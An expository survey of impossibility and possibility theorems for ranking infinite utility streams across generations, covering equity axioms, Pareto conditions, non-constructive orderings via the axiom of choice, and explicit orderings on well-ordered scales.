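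One such function uses the families of streams described above. Within each family, it takes the square root of each generation's level, subtracts the square root of that generation's level in the reference stream, and adds up the differences. A transfer changes only two terms, and the sum rises because the square root is strictly concave. The undiscounted sum of square roots was infinite for whole streams, but here it is measured relative to the reference stream. As before, the function isn't monotonic.

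*The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion* (Alcantud, 2013) shows that this defect is unavoidable. Its theorem uses a weaker principle, altruistic equity, under which narrowing a gap makes a stream strictly better only when the poorer generation gains more than the richer one loses. No function satisfies both monotonicity and altruistic equity if the scale has four levels whose gaps widen towards the bottom, such as 10, 9, 7 and 3.

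In the proof, generations 1 and 2 have levels 10 and 7 in the lower stream and 9 and 9 in the upper one. The upper stream scores higher, since one generation loses 1 and the other gains 2. All later generations have 7 or 3 in a pattern that encodes a real number, with more 7s for a larger number. Choose a generation k that has 3 in the pattern for the smaller number and 7 in the pattern for the larger one. The argument then takes two steps from the upper stream for the smaller number:

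| Stream | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper stream for the smaller number | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| After raising generation 1 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| After narrowing the gap between 2 and k | 10 | 7 | 7 |

The first step cannot lower the score, by monotonicity. The second step must raise it, because generation 2 loses 2 and generation k gains 4. Raising further generations from 3 to 7 then produces the lower stream for the larger number, again without lowering the score. So the intervals are disjoint.

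Pigou–Dalton itself never applies on the scale 10, 9, 7, 3, because no equal transfer between two of these levels produces two others. But the same proof works for Pigou–Dalton on any four equally spaced levels, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both [0,1] and the natural numbers contain such levels, so monotonicity rules out Pigou–Dalton on each.

No function satisfies strong equity on [0,1], even if monotonicity is not required. Dubey and Laguzzi proved in 2026 that a function satisfying strong equity exists exactly when the scale is countable, meaning that its levels can be listed. To see why strong equity fails on [0,1], take any t between 0 and 0.3 and two otherwise identical streams in which the first four generations have (t, 1 − t, 0.4, 0.7) and (t, 1 − t, 0.5, 0.6). The second stream must score higher because the gap between generations 3 and 4 is narrower.

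For any number s larger than t, two steps lead from the second stream for t to the first stream for s. The first step raises generation 1 to s and lowers generation 3 from 0.5 to 0.4. The second lowers generation 2 to 1 − s and raises generation 4 from 0.6 to 0.7. The poorer generation gains in both steps, so the score rises each time. Each t must therefore have its own interval of scores. Only four generations change, so this impossibility would also arise in a society of four people. It comes from requiring any gain to the poorer person to outweigh any loss to the richer one, which Pigou–Dalton does not do.

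On countable scales, some of these functions give a lower score when a generation becomes better off. For example, Dubey and Laguzzi give an explicit formula for seven levels that assigns the most value to the middle three, so moving one generation from the fifth level to the seventh lowers the score. Requiring monotonicity rules this out, but Dubey and Mitra found in 2014 that the scale can then have at most five levels. With five, one can value the levels at 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2 and take a discounted sum. If a richer generation moves down and a poorer one moves up but stays below it, the richer one loses no value and the poorer one gains some.

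The table gives the scales on which some function satisfies each pair of axioms. Moving from Hammond equity to strong equity, which replaces "not worse" with "strictly better", changes these scales in the first two rows but not in the last two. Under weak Pareto, strong equity still requires a well-ordered scale, because it implies Hammond equity. Every well-ordered scale is also sufficient, because one can add to the minimum a compressed strong-equity score that is always smaller than the step to the next level.

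| Efficiency axiom | Hammond equity | Strong equity | Pigou–Dalton | Anonymity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Every scale | Countable scales | Every scale | Every scale |
| Monotonicity | Every scale | At most five levels | None with four equally spaced levels, so not [0,1] | Every scale |
| Weak Pareto | Well-ordered scales | Well-ordered scales | 0, 1, 2, … but not [0,1] | Scales with no copy of the integers |
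| Strong Pareto | At most three levels | At most three levels | None with four equally spaced levels, so not [0,1] | A single level |

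## Orderings without numbers and the debate in infinite ethics

Orderings of streams on the scale [0,1] can satisfy much stronger conditions if streams need not receive scores. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some ordering satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, and Bossert and colleagues proved that such an ordering can also satisfy Pigou–Dalton or Hammond equity. But nobody can write down any of these orderings.

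### From a partial ranking to a complete one

The proofs start with a partial ranking that makes only the comparisons the axioms require. For Hammond equity, this ranking is a version of leximin. A stream x is at least as good as y if, for some n, leximin ranks the first n generations of x at least as high as those of y, and every later generation is at least as well off in x as in y. The ranking puts (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, …) above (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, …), as taking n = 2 shows. But it does not compare (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because for every n, each stream is better for infinitely many later generations.

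For Pigou–Dalton, x ranks above y if a finite chain of swaps, transfers and Pareto improvements, with at least one transfer or improvement, leads from y to x. This ranking is consistent only if no such chain returns to its starting point. None can, because each chain raises the sum of the square roots of utilities over any initial stretch of generations long enough to include every swap and transfer and at least one gainer from each Pareto improvement. Swaps leave this sum unchanged, while transfers and improvements raise it.

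Kenneth Arrow's variant of a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 then shows that the partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. Given two unranked streams, one can put either above the other and add every comparison that follows by transitivity. This cannot cause a contradiction, since a contradiction would mean that the existing comparisons already ranked the pair. One can then repeat the step with another unranked pair.

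No list contains all the streams on [0,1], so we cannot rank them by working through a list of pairs. The proof relies instead on the axiom of choice, which lets us select a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for selecting. The axiom implies that there is a ranking to which no further comparisons can be added, and such a ranking must be complete. The proof does not identify that ranking, and different selections produce different rankings.

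Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, gives another construction, which shows more clearly what has to be selected. It compares the first n generations of two streams by leximin, for every n. One stream may win for some values of n and lose for others, so we must decide which sets of values are decisive. Exactly one of any set and its complement must be decisive, the intersection of two decisive sets must also be decisive, and no finite set may be decisive. Such a selection is a free ultrafilter.

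For example, over the first n terms, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) ties with (0, 1, 0, 1, …) when n is even and is better when n is odd. The full streams are therefore equally good if the set of even numbers is decisive, and the first is better if the set of odd numbers is. We can choose either set to be decisive, but no explicit rule settles all such cases.

### Why anonymous orderings have no description

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no ordering that satisfies weak Pareto and anonymity can be described explicitly. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) confirmed this for utilities in [0,1]. Suppose we draw two streams by choosing every generation's utility at random from [0,1]. Zame proved that if an ordering satisfies both axioms, the event that the first stream is at least as good as the second has no well-defined probability.

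To see why, suppose it had one. By a theorem of Hewitt and Savage, an event unaffected by any reshuffling of finitely many generations has probability 0 or 1. So the probability that the first stream is strictly better is 0 or 1. It can't be 1, because the second is equally likely to be better, so it is 0. Almost all pairs therefore tie, and some stream z ties with almost all others.

About 69% of streams give each generation n at most 1 − 1/4ⁿ. If every generation n in these streams gains half of 1/4ⁿ, the raised streams also have a total probability of about 69%, and by weak Pareto almost all of them are better than z. So 69% of streams tie with z and a different 69% are better than z, which is impossible. As in Alcantud's proof, the argument needs weak Pareto to apply to gains that shrink towards zero.

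Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that events without a probability need not exist if the axiom of choice is replaced by a weaker one that allows only a sequence of choices made one after another. Zame says that this weaker axiom is enough for almost all of formal economics, but it is not enough to prove that an anonymous ordering with weak Pareto exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can write down a formula for a ranking and prove that it satisfies both anonymity and weak Pareto.

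Svensson proved that such an ordering exists, but it is impossible to prove that any particular description fits one.

Zame also claims, mistakenly, in Theorem 1 of his paper that every anonymous ranking leaves almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen construct an ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity and strictly ranks almost all pairs. Two streams tie in their ordering only if one is a finite reshuffling of the other, which has probability 0 for random streams.

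Zame showed that the set of pairs in which the first stream is better contains no subset with positive probability, and that the same is true of the set in which the second stream is better. He inferred that the union of the two sets also contains no such subset. This inference is valid when the two sets have well-defined probabilities. He assumes this for contradiction in his later proofs, so his other theorems still hold.

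Lauwers reached a similar conclusion using non-Ramsey collections of infinite sets of whole numbers. A collection is non-Ramsey if every infinite set of whole numbers has one infinite subset inside the collection and another outside it. Simple rules do not produce such a collection. For example, the collection of sets whose smallest member is even fails this condition, because every infinite subset of the even numbers belongs to it. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that proving a non-Ramsey collection exists requires the axiom of choice or something similar.

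Lauwers proved that any anonymous ordering yields a non-Ramsey collection if it ranks a stream higher whenever infinitely many generations gain and none loses. This holds even with only two utility levels. Lauwers finds it ironic that these collections take their name from Frank Ramsey, whose theorem about finite subsets appeared in 1928, the same year he condemned discounting.

### Hammond equity without anonymity

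The problem remains on [0,1] even without anonymity. Dubey proved in 2016 that any ordering of streams of negative integers satisfying weak Pareto and Hammond equity yields a non-Ramsey collection. Dubey and Laguzzi point out that this extends to every scale with an infinite descending sequence, including [0,1].

On [0,1], one can prove the result with an argument from Alcantud's proof. If neither of two streams ever exceeds 1/2, and the first keeps falling but stays above the second from some generation onwards, then the first is better. This is because finitely many gap-widening changes put it above the second in every generation.

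For each set A of whole numbers, define a stream that keeps its level at the generations in A and falls one step at all others, from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. An infinite set S with members s₁, s₂, s₃, … divides the generations into blocks, with a new block starting at each member. Let the odd stream keep its level in blocks 1, 3, 5, …, and let the even stream keep its level in blocks 2, 4, 6, …. For S = {1, 3, 5, 7, …}, they begin as follows:

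- odd stream: (1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, …)
- even stream: (1/3, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, …)

A set S belongs to the collection if its even stream is strictly better than its odd stream. It remains to show that S always has an infinite subset such that exactly one of the two sets is in the collection.

If S is in the collection, removing s₁ gives a subset outside it. Block 2 becomes block 1, so the old even stream is the new odd stream. The new even stream is like the old odd stream, except that it also falls throughout the old block 1, so it is lower from then on and therefore worse than the old odd stream. The new even stream is thus worse than the new odd stream.

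If S is outside the collection, removing s₁, s₄, s₅, s₈, s₉ and so on leaves the subset s₂, s₃, s₆, s₇, …. The new even stream does not keep its level in the old block 1, but it does in the old blocks 3, 5, 7, … and also in 4, 8, 12, …. It eventually overtakes the old odd stream and stays ahead, so it is better. The new odd stream falls in the old blocks 4, 8, 12, …, which makes it worse than the old even stream. Since the old odd stream was at least as good as the old even one, the new even stream is better than the new odd one, so the subset is in the collection.

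The same proof works for Pigou–Dalton and weak Pareto on [0,1], with one change. A transfer takes as much from one generation as it gives to another, so a stream that is ahead from some generation onwards needs an unlimited total lead to compensate the early generations. We therefore replace each generation n with a group of (n + 2)² generations at the same level. Each later group's total lead is then more than 1, so the combined lead of the later groups is unlimited.

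Dubey and Laguzzi's theorems about Pigou–Dalton orderings do not cover [0,1], because they require infinitely many equal, non-overlapping gaps between utility levels, which cannot fit in a bounded interval. Dubey and Laguzzi leave open whether an explicit ordering on [0,1] can satisfy Pigou–Dalton with no efficiency axiom. They do show that any function that satisfies Pigou–Dalton on eight equally spaced levels yields a non-Ramsey collection, so the functions on [0,1] that Sakamoto and Alcantud proved to exist can have no formula.

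### An explicit ordering for well-ordered scales

If the utility scale is well-ordered, Dubey and Laguzzi can describe an ordering that satisfies strong Pareto, strong equity, Hammond equity and Pigou–Dalton. To compare two streams, they start with the lowest utility level and look for the earliest generation that is at that level in one stream and above it in the other. The stream in which this generation is above the level is better. If there is no such generation, they move to the next level up and look for the earliest generation that is at or below that level in only one stream, and so on.

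Suppose the levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, since Hammond equity imposes no restriction with fewer than four levels. The ordering ranks (2, 1, 2, 2, …) above (3, 0, 2, 2, …) because generation 2 is at level 0 only in the second stream. Neither (2, 1, 2, 2, …) nor (1, 3, 2, 2, …) contains a 0, so the comparison between them moves to level 1. Generation 1 is at or below level 1 only in (1, 3, 2, 2, …), so (2, 1, 2, 2, …) ranks higher.

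The method fails on [0,1] because there may be no lowest level at which two streams differ. For example, (1, 1/3, 1/5, …) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/6, …) differ at levels arbitrarily close to 0.

The ordering is explicit but hard to defend ethically. It ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, …) above (0, 3, 3, 3, …) because generation 1 is at level 0 only in the second stream, and this decides the ranking regardless of the other generations' levels. Some favouritism is unavoidable in an explicit ordering that satisfies strong Pareto, since Lauwers's theorem shows that no such ordering can also satisfy anonymity on a scale with at least two levels.

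Dubey and Laguzzi use their ordering to correct a pattern suggested by four earlier papers, two by Dubey and Mitra and two by Dubey. In those papers, the scales that allow a function seemed to be the same as those that allow an explicit ordering. The table shows that this holds for some combinations of axioms but not for others:

| Axioms | Scales with some function | Scales with some explicit ordering |
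| --- | --- | --- |
| Hammond equity, weak Pareto | Well-ordered scales | Well-ordered scales |
| Hammond equity, strong Pareto | At most three levels | Well-ordered scales |
| Strong equity, monotonicity | At most five levels | Well-ordered scales |
| Strong equity alone | Countable scales | Well-ordered scales and some others, but none with a copy of the integers |
| Anonymity, strong Pareto | A single level | A single level |

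The same pattern holds for weak Pareto and Hammond equity, the two axioms in Alcantud's theorem. Wherever his impossibility arises, some orderings without a numerical score satisfy both axioms, but nobody can describe any of them.

### Scores, completeness and usability

A score is useful in practice because a planner can maximise it instead of comparing options two at a time. In his 2014 survey, Lauwers says that the main use of a continuous function is to make stronger mathematical techniques available, but that this is no advantage if the function represents an ordering that nobody can construct. A planner needs a formula, and a score can exist without one, as happens with strong equity on the integers. The threshold ordering of Dubey and Laguzzi, also on the integers, has a formula but no function that represents it.

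In *The possibility of ordering infinite utility streams*, Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004) argue that representability and continuity are "technical rather than ethical in nature" and can be too demanding when the future is endless. They add that some of their orderings violate these requirements only when comparing streams that differ for infinitely many generations.

That defence works for Pigou–Dalton, because differences in the sum of square roots give scores to all streams that agree from some generation onwards. It fails for Hammond equity with strong Pareto on [0,1], where even the leximin ordering for two people cannot be represented by scores. But it fits Alcantud's theorem, because weak Pareto compares only streams that differ in every generation. One could therefore give equal scores to all streams that agree from some generation onwards without violating either of his axioms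 among them.

Lauwers objects to any use of non-constructive orderings. He argues that how to evaluate policies for the distant future is a normative question, so the discussion should include only criteria that someone can construct. He would rather give up completeness, and he sees an incomplete ranking as the result of taking an unbiased position. Svensson's theorem and its extensions are still useful on this view, because they guarantee that the partial ranking has a consistent completion.

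A partial ranking can settle some practical questions. In an example from Lauwers's survey, a society can cut its forest at a sustainable rate, which gives every generation a utility of 0.25. Or it can let the forest grow for n generations, who each get 0.1, and then use it up over the next n generations, who each get 1, leaving 0 for everyone after them. With a discount factor of 0.95 and n = 16, the second plan has a discounted average of about 0.30, so it ranks above preserving the forest. The partial leximin ranking puts preservation first, because the lowest utility among the first 32 generations is then 0.25 instead of 0.1, and every later generation is better off too.

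But the same ranking does not settle whether generation 1 should make a permanent investment that changes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …) into (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, …). A planner still has to choose between the two. Lauwers cites a 1978 proposal by Ferejohn and Page to use principles of intertemporal equity as side conditions on discounting. The principles would rule out gross inequities, and discounting would decide among the remaining options.

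Another response is to make the ranking more decisive. For example, we can call x at least as good as y if, for every large enough n, leximin favours x or ties over the first n generations. This ranks 0.5 forever above the investment, because the investment would leave generation 1 the worst off. But it also ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …) only because the good years start earlier.

Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, object to criteria that depend on the order of generations in this way. Their axiom of permutation invariance requires that if we rearrange two streams in the same way, even by moving infinitely many generations, their ranking must not change. The partial leximin ranking satisfies it, but no complete ranking can satisfy both this axiom and strong Pareto. Goodman and Lederman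 credit the result to the philosopher Amanda Askell. The proof uses three streams:

- x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
- y = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- z = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

Swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns x into y and y into x. If either were better, the other would have to be better too, so a complete ranking must treat them as equally good. By strong Pareto, x is better than z, so y is too. But swapping generations 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on turns y into z and z into y, so z would also have to be better than y.

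This argument uses neither scores nor the axiom of choice, so it also applies to Svensson's orderings. They satisfy anonymity for finite rearrangements but must violate permutation invariance. A defender of completeness could reply that generations, unlike people in general, come in a natural order. Goodman and Lederman answer that Ramsey's idea of impartiality makes a person's position in time irrelevant, and that a single generation might contain infinitely many people, who have no natural order.

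Their main theorem limits how decisive a ranking can be. It covers streams with finitely many different levels and adds an axiom called quasi-independence, which requires that if x is at least as good as y, this remains true after each is averaged with the same third stream, using the same weights. Under the three axioms, no ranking makes more comparisons than the one that adds up the differences between two streams whenever the total does not depend on the order of addition.

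However, quasi-independence excludes the egalitarian views in Alcantud's theorem. Suppose (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, …) and (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, …) are equally good, and average each of them with (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, …). The first stays the same and the second becomes 0.5 for every generation. So (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, …) must be at least as good as complete equality, which contradicts Pigou–Dalton. Goodman and Lederman leave open whether an egalitarian version of their theorem exists. They don't need quasi-independence when there are only two utility levels, so egalitarians face the same limit in that case. A ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and permutation invariance can compare two such streams only if at least one of them is better for at most finitely many generations.
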